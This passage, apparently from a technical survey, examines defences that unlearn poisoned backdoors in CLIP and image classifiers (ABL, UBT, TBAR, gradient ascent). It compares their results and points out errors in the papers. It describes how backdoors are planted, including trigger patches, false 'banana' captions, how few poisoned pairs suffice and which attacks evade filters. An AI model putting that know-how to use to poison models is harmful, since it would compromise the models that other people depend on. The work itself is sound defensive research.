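where $D_b$ is the isolated set and $D_c$ is everything else. The minus sign makes the second term gradient ascent. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Blended did better than most against the defence, with 16% left, perhaps because clean pictures can also contain faint overlays.

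The isolated 1% of training images made up only a tenth of the poisoned images, and the rest stayed in the training data. Li and colleagues tried ten other ways of using the same isolated images, such as shuffling their labels, or deleting them and retraining from scratch. All ten left the BadNets success rate above 99.9%, while gradient ascent cut it to 3%. Even with half of the dataset poisoned, unlearning 1% of the images cut the BadNets success rate to 5%. The poisoned images share one target class, so a model that unlearns the link between the trigger and that class on some of them largely loses it on the rest.

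### ABL on CLIP

Bansal and colleagues adapted ABL to CLIP as a baseline for their own defence. They replaced the isolation step with a similarity filter: a clean CLIP scored all three million pairs, and the 10,000 with the lowest similarity became the suspects. They then trained a model from scratch with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_c)+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{i\in D_p}\langle I_i,T_i\rangle^2$$

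in which the second term pushes the similarity of each suspect pair toward zero, with a weight of $\alpha$.

Unlearning the suspected pairs didn't remove the backdoors, and the attack success rate stayed above 99% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The suspects included about 970 of the 1,500 BadNets pairs and 814 of the Blended ones, so more than 500 poisoned pairs remained in CLIP's training data, and 75 are enough for a backdoor. For the label-consistent attack, whose captions are true, the filter found only three of the 1,500 poisoned pairs, while a random draw of as many pairs as the filter selected would have found about five.

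Bansal and colleagues also looked for ABL's original signal in CLIP and found that the similarity of poisoned pairs rises faster during training than that of clean pairs. But the best time to check changed with the number of poisoned pairs, which a defender doesn't know. When they took the 5,000 most similar pairs after eight passes, they caught 368 of 1,000 Blended pairs, and the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time. Giving the unlearning term more weight didn't help. Chen and colleagues later measured ABL as a detector on CC3M and got an average AUROC of 0.58, which is little better than guessing.

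An incomplete list was enough on CIFAR-10 but not here, probably partly because the classifier's list held only poisoned images, whereas nine tenths of the pairs on the CLIP list were clean. The timing also differed: ABL applied gradient ascent at the end, with a very low learning rate, while the CLIP version ran both terms from the start, so training on the missed pairs could keep reinforcing the backdoor throughout.

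The result was worse still on a fine-tuned CLIP model. Liu and colleagues ran ABL in the usual test, with the 5,000 least similar pairs as the forget set. The data contained only 1,500 poisoned pairs, so at least 70% of the forget set was clean. The BadNets success rate rose from 80.92% to 89.63%, and clean accuracy fell from 62.61% to 51.55%. (The running text gives 99.95% for BadNets, but the table lists that number under Blended.) Liu and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the clean pairs in the forget set, and say the backdoor grew stronger because some poisoned pairs were left out of it.

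### How UBT picks its forget set

Unlearning Backdoor Threats (UBT), the method in the two 2024 papers by Liang et al. and Liu et al., starts with the same 5,000 suspect pairs and adds a second round of selection.

A clean CLIP first scores every pair, and the 1% with the lowest similarity become the suspect set $D_{\text{susp}}$. The other 495,000 pairs form $D_{\text{normal}}$. UBT then takes a copy of the poisoned model and deliberately makes its backdoor stronger, by training it with

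$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{susp}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{susp}}}\left[S_\theta(I_i,T_i)-1\right]^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{normal}},\theta)$$

where $S_\theta$ is the cosine similarity of an image and its caption. The first term pulls the similarity of every suspect pair toward 1. Poisoned pairs get there easily, since they share a trigger that the model already links to bananas. A clean suspect, say a harbour photo with an irrelevant caption, has little in common with the others, and the model has to memorise it individually. The second term, which is ordinary training on the normal pairs, works against such memorising.

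In a trial with 1,000 BadNets pairs, the poisoned suspects reached an average similarity of about 0.94 and the clean ones about 0.76. Without the second term, the similarities of both groups rose together and were almost indistinguishable.

Liang and colleagues print this loss with +1 in place of −1. That version is lowest when the similarity is −1, so minimising it would push the suspect images away from their captions, but the accompanying text describes raising their similarity. Liu and colleagues print the corrected sign.

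UBT then ranks the suspects by their similarity in the overfitted copy and keeps the top $k=\sqrt{0.01\,|D|}$. For 500,000 pairs this is $\sqrt{5000}$, or about 71. The selected pairs have low similarity in a clean model but very high similarity in the overfitted copy, where the backdoor is exaggerated. A clean pair with an odd caption can also have low similarity in the clean model, but it is unlikely to have very high similarity in the overfitted copy.

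### How UBT unlearns them

Seventy-one pairs make a small training set, so UBT combines every selected image with every selected caption, which gives 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs, or about 1% of the dataset. This is valid because a patched street photo with any banana caption is as much a poisoned pair as the one the attacker planted.

Recombining the pairs should also limit the damage from selecting a clean pair by mistake. If one of the 71 pairs is clean, its image or caption appears in 141 of the 5,041 combinations, but 140 of those combine it with a caption or image from another pair. Pushing those apart does little harm, because most of them don't belong together anyway.

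UBT also shortens the captions, which is what "token-level unlearning" refers to. An attribution method scores how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the match between image and caption, and UBT keeps the tokens that score above 0.1. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a caption about a girl sitting beside baskets of fruit and eating a banana becomes "baskets fruit banana". The model then unlearns the link between the trigger and the banana without also being pushed away from girls who are sitting down.

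The two papers describe the choice of tokens differently. Liang and colleagues write of forgetting the less influential tokens, which sounds like the reverse of Liu and colleagues' choice to keep the influential ones. In the second paper, the formula for the forget set contains both the full and the shortened captions, about 10,000 pairs in all, but the algorithm lists only the 5,041 recombined pairs.

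Finally, UBT discards the overfitted copy, goes back to the poisoned model, and minimises the average similarity over the forget set:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{unlearn}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unlearn}}}S_\theta(I_i,T_i)$$

Both papers treat this as gradient ascent, though strictly it isn't ascent on the CLIP loss, because it pushes each image and its caption apart without comparing the caption with any others. Only the shortness of the run protects the model's other knowledge. The first paper uses three passes, and the second uses five, or about 400 steps with 64 pairs each. The defender has no trigger with which to check progress during the run.

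Liu and colleagues deal with the missing check by assuming that attack success and clean accuracy fall together, and that removing the backdoor therefore involves a small loss of accuracy. But in their own run of ABL, clean accuracy fell by eleven points and the backdoor became stronger.

### Results

These are the main results of Liu and colleagues, in per cent. The TrojVQA attack puts a trigger in both the text and the image.

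| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.92 | 0.00 | 62.61 | 61.51 |
| Blended | 97.99 | 0.08 | 62.58 | 60.60 |
| SIG | 90.90 | 0.27 | 62.77 | 62.70 |
| SSBA | 66.22 | 4.33 | 62.77 | 62.20 |
| TrojVQA | 96.19 | 0.00 | 62.45 | 62.13 |

UBT almost completely removes four of the five backdoors and lowers clean accuracy by at most two points. SSBA is the exception, but its row may contain a mistake. In the earlier paper, Liang and colleagues report exactly these SSBA scores, 62.20% and 4.33%, for UBT without token masking, and an attack success rate of 2.81% for the full method. Liu and colleagues probably copied the wrong line.

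On six classification datasets besides ImageNet, with targets chosen to suit each, UBT reduced the BadNets success rate to 0.02% or less. Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10, from 90.3% to 88.0%. UBT also worked for retrieval, in which the model searches a collection for the image or text that best matches a query. The success rate fell from 80.8% to 0.1% on the Flickr30K dataset and from 67.8% to 0.06% on COCO, while ordinary retrieval performance fell by one point or less. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in training sets of between 250,000 and a million pairs, the success rate after unlearning never exceeded 0.5%.

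Liu and colleagues also measured how far UBT's model is from one retrained on clean data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. After the BadNets attack, the divergence was 0.074 for UBT and 0.263 for CleanCLIP, the clean fine-tuning defence of Bansal and colleagues, but only 0.035 for the poisoned model before any defence. The poisoned model was also closer to the retrained one than UBT's was in the other three attacks for which they report the measure. UBT removes the backdoor but moves the model away from the retrained one in other respects, so it is better described as deleting a behaviour than as undoing the influence of the data.

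UBT also saves less time than it appears to. It took 7,402 seconds and CleanCLIP took 11,400. Liu and colleagues add the 2,826 seconds of the original fine-tuning to both and report that UBT is 28% faster. Most of UBT's time presumably goes into the overfitting stage, which makes five passes over all the data, and very little into the unlearning.

The comparison leaves out repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect pairs. The defender could do this in about 2,826 seconds, because the clean CLIP that scores the pairs in this test is the same model that the attacker started from. Whether this would remove the backdoor depends on how many poisoned pairs the filter misses. Chen and colleagues used a better filter, CASCADE, and found that training on the pairs it had not flagged did remove the backdoor. Unlearning should be worthwhile where the original training took a lot of compute, as in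 pre-training from scratch, but both UBT papers test only fine-tuning.

UBT also has a check meant to avoid altering clean models. If a model has a backdoor, the similarities in the forget set should be high and close together. If they aren't, UBT leaves the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues report a result for one clean model, which UBT correctly identified, so its accuracy stayed at 62.69%, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 59.38%. The main text gives no threshold or error rate for the check, so it is hard to know how often UBT would alter a clean model.

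### Selection does most of the work

Both papers put token-level unlearning in their titles. The ablations, in which Liu and colleagues varied the last stage and left the selection alone, suggest that it contributes very little:

| Masking in the last stage | BadNets CA | BadNets ASR | Blended CA | Blended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.29 | 0.01 | 60.81 | 0.16 |
| Captions only (UBT) | 61.51 | 0.00 | 60.56 | 0.08 |
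| Images only | 61.20 | 0.15 | 59.90 | 0.20 |
| Both | 61.02 | 0.02 | 60.33 | 0.15 |

Plain gradient ascent on the selected pairs already lowers the attack success rate for BadNets to 0.01%. Masking, which shortens the captions, raises clean accuracy by 0.22 points on BadNets and lowers it by 0.25 on Blended, differences that could easily be noise. For SIG, the earlier paper reports very slightly better results without masking on both scores. The only visible benefit is on SSBA, where masking cut the attack success rate from 4.33% to 2.81%.

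Masking parts of the images was no better. The attribution method can find a BadNets patch, but a Blended or SIG trigger covers the whole image, so no region containing only the trigger can be cut out.

Masking can't rescue a bad selection either. When Liu and colleagues added it to ABL, the BadNets success rate went from 89.63% to 89.56%.

This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of selection, because ABL also kept training on the remaining pairs, including poisoned ones, while the last stage of UBT trains only on the forget set. Running that last stage on the 5,000 unsorted suspects would show how much of the gap comes from each difference. Separate evidence also suggests that selection is important. Abdelraheem and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a perfect forget set, 1,500 images that all carried the trigger, and it performed well on CLIP without any of UBT's additions.

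### Does theory explain the small forget set?

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that a small forget set should be enough. It uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on the ones it trained on. Write $g$ for that gap, the expected loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

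$$g\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_D\,\|\,Q_0)+\log\frac{n+2}{\delta}}{2n-1}}$$

$Q_0$ is a probability distribution over models before training on the $n$ examples in $D$, and $Q_D$ is the distribution afterwards. Both losses are averaged over $Q_D$. The KL term measures how far training has to move the model. If it is small, few examples are needed to keep the gap between the losses small. In unlearning, this would mean that what the model forgets on a few triggered images carries over to other triggered images.

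To get a number of examples out of this, Liu and colleagues loosen the bound and require it to be at most $r$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_D\,\|\,Q_0)+C_0}{(2n-1)^{\epsilon}}}\le r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_D\,\|\,Q_0)+C_0}{r^2}\right)^{1/\epsilon}+\frac12$$

with $C_0$ a constant and $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The paper puts the factor of 2 inside the bracket, next to $r^2$, which makes the required number too small by a factor of $2^{1/\epsilon-1}$. The slip doesn't affect the qualitative point.

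They then argue that a poisoned model is close to one retrained on clean data, because the two training sets differ in only 0.3% of the pairs. They put the divergence between these two models at about a quarter of that between the retrained model and the original pre-trained CLIP.

If $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the constant is ignored, a quarter of the divergence requires a quarter of the examples, which is 125,000 pairs instead of 500,000 and still far more than 71. A smaller $\epsilon$ would give a larger reduction, but $\epsilon$ only enters when the bound is loosened and has nothing to do with backdoors. Liu and colleagues concede that the bound is too loose to give a size and that they chose 1% through experiments.

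The theorem also assumes that examples are drawn independently at random, but UBT picks its pairs by their score and then uses each image 71 times. The bound covers only how well the forgetting generalises. A defender also wants a small forget set to limit the damage to clean accuracy, and the bound doesn't cover that.

A simpler explanation, which seems better, is that images with the trigger sit close together in a poisoned model's embedding space, whatever else they show, and all have the same target. An update that moves 71 of them away from "banana" will therefore tend to move the rest too. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiments with ABL, which removed the backdoor using a small part of the poisoned examples.

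### Where it should fail, and later tests

UBT needs the training data and a clean reference model. That model must also score the poisoned pairs as badly matched, or UBT won't flag them. Neither paper reports a test on the label-consistent attack, but Bansal and colleagues found only three pairs out of 1,500 with the same kind of filter, which suggests that UBT's first step would miss it.

Liu and colleagues also assume that an attacker will plant more than $\sqrt{0.01\,|D|}$ poisoned pairs, because fewer would not give a high success rate. That threshold is 71 pairs in their own test and about 173 in the full CC3M dataset, but Bansal and colleagues had already reached a 95% success rate with 75. Against an attack that small, at least 98 of the pairs UBT selects from full CC3M would be clean. The recombination might reduce the resulting damage, but no experiment covers this case.

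Neither UBT paper includes an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) in its main text. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned images above ABL's threshold, but they leave the question to future work.

*BadCLIP++* has the most extensive later test of UBT. The paper presents a new attack and runs UBT against it and twelve older attacks, on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. UBT cut the success rate of the original BadCLIP attack from 98.81% to 0.02%, but the new attack still succeeded 98.67% of the time. The results don't show how many poisoned pairs UBT had selected, so either the selection or the unlearning could have failed against the new attack.

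Clean accuracy fell more in these tests than in the original ones. It dropped from 58.5% to 50.0% after SIG, compared with a loss of less than a tenth of a point for Liu and colleagues, and from 58.4% to 50.1% after WaNet. The attack success rates for BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA are harder to interpret. They are 0.00%, 0.08%, 0.27% and 4.33%, identical to those of Liu and colleagues, who used a different image encoder. Two zeros can agree by chance, but the other three matches are very unlikely in a fresh run, so these four results shouldn't count as a replication. The results for BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, which have no counterpart in the UBT papers, are more informative.

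One related method tackles a weakness that UBT's scores can't reveal. UBT teaches the model that a patched street is not a banana, but nothing in its last stage teaches that it is a street. Attack success rate doesn't register the difference. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), which protects ordinary classifiers, uses CLIP to split the data into a clean part $D_c$ and a poisoned part $D_p$ and then trains with three losses. One relearns the clean part, and another unlearns the labels of the poisoned part:

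$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}}=\sum_{i\in D_p}\log(p_{i,y_i}+\epsilon)$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the model gives to the label in the data, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the loss from going to minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. The third loss moves the model's predictions on the poisoned images toward CLIP's zero-shot predictions for them, so the prediction for a patched street moves toward "street" as well as away from "banana". Using this loss on a poisoned CLIP would require a second, clean CLIP to supply the predictions, which a defender who can run UBT already has.

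## Unlearning when the trigger is known

UBT can fail by picking the wrong pairs or by not unlearning the right ones. A defender who knows the real trigger faces only the second problem, because every pair in their forget set belongs there. They can also measure the attack success rate, so they know when to stop unlearning. Few defenders will know the trigger, but experiments with a perfect forget set show how well unlearning can work once somebody has found the backdoor. The two main studies of this kind seem to contradict each other.

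### A negative result

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, using a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training compute. The benchmark was a model retrained without the poison, and no method came close to it on every attack.

They worked with two models. One was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The other was GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. They poisoned roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data in four ways:

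- Targeted: faint changes to some training images make the ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen test picture.
- Indiscriminate: heavier changes lower the ResNet-18's accuracy on all pictures.
- Gaussian: random noise in the training examples does no visible harm, and the researchers test whether the trained model still bears a trace of that particular noise.
- Backdoor: the word "Disney" in a review makes GPT-2 give the attacker's answer.

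Four of the unlearning methods only train the whole network or its last layers further on the clean data. Gradient ascent uses only the poisoned examples. SCRUB and NegGrad+ combine clean training with updates that push the model away from what it learned from the poisoned examples, and SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for those examples.

Several methods did more harm than the poison. Indiscriminate poisoning of 750 images left the ResNet-18 with 81.67% accuracy. Ten more passes over the clean data raised that to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% from retraining, but gradient ascent reduced it to 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes. The paper calls SCRUB a complete failure against this attack, but in its results SCRUB raised accuracy from 69.62% to 84.15% at the highest poisoning rate.

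Gradient ascent partly removed the effect of the Gaussian poison. A test that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise patterns flagged 2.8% of the poisoned ones before unlearning and 1.8% afterwards. A rate of 1% would mean that no trace of the poison was left. However, accuracy fell to 62.1%, compared with 89.9% after retraining. Ascent also had some effect on the targeted attack, but again lowered accuracy by well over ten points. None of the methods tried on GPT-2 removed its backdoor.

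Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than ordinary examples do, too far to undo with a small compute budget. They may also move the weights in a direction perpendicular to the updates that clean data produces, so that more clean training never reverses the change. The evidence for the second explanation comes from linear regression on synthetic data, a setting very different from CLIP. If that explanation is right, it is a problem only for methods that rely on clean data. A defender who could estimate the direction in which the poison moved the weights might reverse that change without disturbing much else.

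### Task vectors and TBAR

Abdelraheem and colleagues do this with a method called TBAR, short for "Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic". It borrows from task arithmetic, an earlier technique for editing models. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ on some task *k* gives new weights $\theta_k^{\star}$, and the difference is the task vector:

$$\tau_k=\theta_k^{\star}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\tau_k$$

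The vector has one entry for every weight in the network. Adding it with a positive $\alpha$ gives the model the skill, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the skill.

This kind of editing is only useful if changing one skill leaves the others alone, a property called weight disentanglement. Abdelraheem and colleagues treat the backdoor as a task of its own, with triggered images $D_t$ as its domain, next to an ordinary task on clean images $D_c$. The weights are disentangled if, for every image $x$ in either domain,

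$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c)\,\mathbb{1}(x\in D_c)+f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t)\,\mathbb{1}(x\in D_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Moving the weights along the trigger vector $\tau_t$ then changes the output only for triggered images, and moving them along $\tau_c$ changes it only for clean ones. With $\alpha_t=0$, the model would keep everything it had learned about clean images and would treat a picture of a street with the trigger patch as a street, as the original CLIP did.

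The defender can't read $\tau_t$ off the poisoned model, because the attacker trained both tasks at once. TBAR estimates it by making the backdoor stronger. The defender stamps the trigger on 1,500 fresh images, gives each a caption about bananas, and fine-tunes the poisoned model $\theta_b$ on these pairs alone, which produces $\theta_{b+t}$. The rest is subtraction:

$$\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

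UBT also exaggerates the backdoor, but only to find the poisoned pairs, and then discards the exaggerated model, whereas TBAR uses the exaggeration to determine the direction in which to unlearn.

The defender chooses $\alpha$ by trying a range of values on a validation set, which contained 5,000 ImageNet training images in the main tests. In tests with WaNet, values 10% above or below the best one changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point and hardly affected attack success.

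### Results on CLIP

These results are percentages from the usual test with the real trigger. Gradient ascent used the same forget sets. ViT-L/14 is a larger vision transformer than ViT-B/32.

| Model | Trigger | CA / ASR before | CA / ASR, gradient ascent | CA / ASR, TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNets | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.89 / 7.95 | 59.28 / 0.38 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 59.92 / 0.01 | 60.46 / 0.09 |
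| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 58.71 / 0.04 | 60.14 / 0.05 |
| ViT-B/32 | SIG | 61.36 / 99.01 | 58.25 / 0.10 | 59.02 / 0.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNets | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.08 / 0.00 | 74.16 / 0.14 |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 73.42 / 0.00 | 74.25 / 0.19 |
| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 73.17 / 0.02 | 74.08 / 0.19 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 73.20 / 0.02 | 72.67 / 0.14 |

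TBAR removes all of these backdoors almost completely. Plain gradient ascent does too, except for BadNets on the smaller model. On ViT-L/14, ascent leaves slightly less of the backdoor in all four cases, while TBAR keeps slightly more clean accuracy in three. The case for TBAR over ascent is therefore weak when the trigger is known and the stopping point is well chosen.

Removing the BadCLIP backdoor reduced clean accuracy the most. With TBAR, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points on ViT-L/14 and from 61.41% to 56.58% on ViT-B/32. The drop may be larger because the BadCLIP trigger exploits features that CLIP already associates with the target, so less of the backdoor is separate from the model's ordinary knowledge.

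Because the defender tunes $\alpha$ on ImageNet pictures, the model could score well on ImageNet but be damaged elsewhere. Abdelraheem and colleagues checked two other datasets, SUN397 (photographs of scenes) and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes). After TBAR removed BadNets, Blended or WaNet from ViT-B/32, accuracy on these datasets was at most 1.8 points lower than in the poisoned model.

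They also ran smaller experiments on classifiers, fine-tuning only CLIP's image encoder and poisoning 3% of the images. With a forget set of 2,000 images, TBAR cut the average attack success rate to 2% or less on SUN397, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy by one to four points.

When the researchers varied the size of the forget set for BadNets and fine-tuned for one pass, larger sets brought no steady improvement. The set's composition had a larger effect. Diluting the triggered images with clean ones consistently worsened the trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success, which agrees with the evidence from poisoned training data that purity matters more than completeness. The forget set of 1,500 pairs is small only in comparison with the 100,000 clean pairs that the fine-tuning defences in the same test used. The attacker had also planted 1,500 pairs, and in the classifier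 experiments the forget set was larger than the number of poisoned images.

### Measuring the disentanglement

Good unlearning results are what disentanglement predicts, but something else could produce them too. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore measured the disentanglement error, which is the rate at which adding one vector changes predictions in the other's domain:

$$\begin{aligned}\xi(\alpha_c,\alpha_t)=\;&\Pr_{x\in D_c}\!\left[f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c)\neq f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)\right]\\+\;&\Pr_{x\in D_t}\!\left[f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t)\neq f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)\right]\end{aligned}$$

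Here $f$ is the predicted class. The trigger vector was $\hat\tau_t$, scaled so that subtracting it brings attack success to zero. The clean vector was the rest of the total change from the original CLIP to the poisoned model. For all three triggers tested on ViT-B/32, the error was low over a wide range of coefficients.

The first term of this error was bound to be low. With both coefficients at 1, the combined model is the poisoned model, and the model with only the clean vector is the one TBAR has cleaned. The first term therefore measures how much unlearning changed the predictions on clean images, and the accuracy scores had already shown that it changed them little. The second term is more informative because it tests whether adding only the trigger vector to the original CLIP makes its predictions on triggered images match the poisoned model's. A low error there is good evidence that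 the vector carries the backdoor by itself.

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned two copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 on the same task, one with poisoned data and one without, and subtracted the clean weights from the poisoned ones. As they added larger multiples of this difference to the clean model, attack success rose sharply while accuracy stayed intact. A defender couldn't compute this difference without a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, but the result is evidence that doesn't depend on how TBAR constructs its vectors.

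### Moving a vector to another model

If a trigger vector holds only the backdoor, a defender should be able to extract it from one infected model and subtract it from another. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from a poisoned ImageNet classifier and applied them to two others with the same trigger. The CIFAR-100 model also had the same target (orange), but the SUN397 model had a different one (river).

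On CIFAR-100, the borrowed vectors cut attack success from more than 99% to below 0.6% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. On SUN397, they cut it to 0.99% for BadNets and 1.72% for WaNet. They worked less well against Blended on SUN397, where attack success fell from 99.85% to 5.08% and clean accuracy fell 11.9 points, from 74.81% to 62.91%. A vector estimated on the SUN397 model itself had removed the same kind of backdoor completely while lowering clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

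Abdelraheem and colleagues read the transfer as a sign that the vectors encode a general pattern, from trigger to wrong answer, whatever the answer is. The WaNet result fits this well, since removing the backdoor lowered accuracy on SUN397 by only about one point. The Blended result suggests that the vector also held information about ImageNet or about oranges, and that removing the river backdoor required subtracting so much of the vector that it damaged the model's knowledge of scenes.

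Pawlak and colleagues found the same limit when they added vectors instead of subtracting them. A second backdoor vector strengthened the first considerably when the two came from different training runs or used different patch positions, but less when they had different target classes or came from different tasks. All these models also started from the same pre-trained CLIP, so the results don't show that a vector would work on a model that started from a different one.

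### Why gradient ascent works and then does damage

Abdelraheem and colleagues compared TBAR with gradient ascent after each pass. TBAR's results stayed steady, while gradient ascent matched them for only a pass or two, after which clean accuracy often dropped.

A short calculation shows why the two begin alike. Suppose that TBAR's fine-tuning lasts for a single step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Then $\theta_{b+t}=\theta_b-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_b)$, with the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measured on the forget set, and subtracting the vector gives

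$$\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)=\theta_b+\alpha\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_b)$$

This is a step of gradient ascent. The methods differ only over multiple steps. TBAR computes all its gradients on a model that still works, then moves the weights along one straight line, so the defender can move back along it if $\alpha$ proves too large. Ascent computes each gradient on a model that earlier ascent steps have already altered. Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that its first steps find a direction that suppresses the backdoor, and that later steps move in arbitrary directions largely unrelated to the backdoor.

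Ascent also has no natural brake. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, work this out for a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Let $p_{y^*}$ be the probability that the model gives to the attacker's target and $p_k$ the probability of any other class. Gradient ascent pushes the scores behind these probabilities, the logits $z$, by

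$$\Delta z_{y^*}\propto-(1-p_{y^*}),\qquad \Delta z_k\propto+p_k$$

When the model classifies a patched image of a street as a banana with near certainty, $1-p_{y^*}$ is close to zero and the unlearning gradient is weak. The gradient grows as the backdoor fades and is strongest once the backdoor is gone. In ordinary training, by contrast, the gradient shrinks as the model gets the answer right.

The training schedule may have worsened the loss of accuracy. Abdelraheem and colleagues used the same settings for ascent as for TBAR, including a learning rate that rises for the first 50 steps. A pass over 1,500 pairs in batches of 128 takes 12 steps, so the learning rate was still rising when accuracy began to suffer after the second pass. A lower or decreasing learning rate might have delayed the damage.

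A defender who has the trigger and some validation images can stop gradient ascent in time. The instability is a bigger problem for a defender who has only a reconstructed trigger and so can't measure how often the real attack succeeds. Restricting the direction of each step may help. *UPGP* (2026) removes any component of the unlearning gradient that would affect clean examples. It reports that attack success fell by an average of 96.34 points over six attacks, with performance on the main task intact.

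### Where the trigger's effect goes

The same formula also shows that ascent raises every other class in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. If that class is "toaster" for patched images, ascent can turn a banana backdoor into a toaster backdoor. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that plain gradient ascent shifts the trigger's effect to other classes in this way, and adds a penalty that limits the strength of the ascent. Chapagain and colleagues, who work with text classifiers, drop ascent and train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger.

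Attack success rate can't detect such a shift, so TBAR's near-zero scores don't show how the cleaned CLIP classifies a street image containing the trigger patch. If the weights were perfectly disentangled, a well-chosen $\alpha$ would restore the label "street", but perfect disentanglement is an idealisation. The share of triggered images assigned to their true class would show how often the model recovers the correct label. UPGP reports this score and raises it by 83.68 points.

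Unlearning a known trigger may also leave other ways to reach the target. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) made small image classifiers unlearn the real trigger until it worked no better than chance, but could often still reach the target with other patterns. However, they optimised these patterns separately for each image, and such patterns can also fool models that have no backdoor.

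### Scale or a different kind of attack?

Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that scale explains why their findings conflict with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Earlier work on model editing found that disentanglement improves with the size of the model and its training data, and they hypothesise that this makes unlearning in CLIP easier, by gradient ascent as well as by TBAR. Their own results give this some support. Removing BadNets, Blended and WaNet with TBAR lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points on ViT-B/32, but by only 0.5 to 0.7 on the larger ViT-L/14.

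TBAR also worked on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet alone with DINO, a method that learns from images without captions. Attack success on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.11% or less, so removal doesn't require hundreds of millions of training images. But clean accuracy fell by about five points for both Blended and WaNet, compared with 3.5 and 1.1 points for CLIP ViT-B/32. The worst result came from ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, even though it was pre-trained on the 400 million image-text pairs of LAION-400M. Removing BadNets on SUN397 lowered its clean accuracy by 9.5 points and left an attack success rate of 5.11%.

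The difference between the attacks seems a better explanation. A CLIP backdoor links a single feature, the patch, to a single wrong answer, and unlearning has to break that one link. The targeted, indiscriminate and Gaussian poisons in Pawelczyk and colleagues' image experiments contain no trigger and have no such feature in common.

The labels also differ. Those three attacks alter the images but keep the correct labels, so gradient ascent on the poisoned examples trains the ResNet-18 not to classify a slightly noisy cat as a cat. Much of the lost accuracy could come from this alone. The captions in CLIP's forget set are false, so pushing a patched street image away from "banana" doesn't conflict with any correct association the model should have.

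Small models can unlearn a patch backdoor too. Anti-Backdoor Learning showed this on CIFAR-10, although it unlearned the backdoor while still training on the remaining data, which protects accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that earlier studies had some success using SSD against BadNets, and attribute the difference to their own attacks, which were more adversarial. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, found that how well unlearning removes known poison varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

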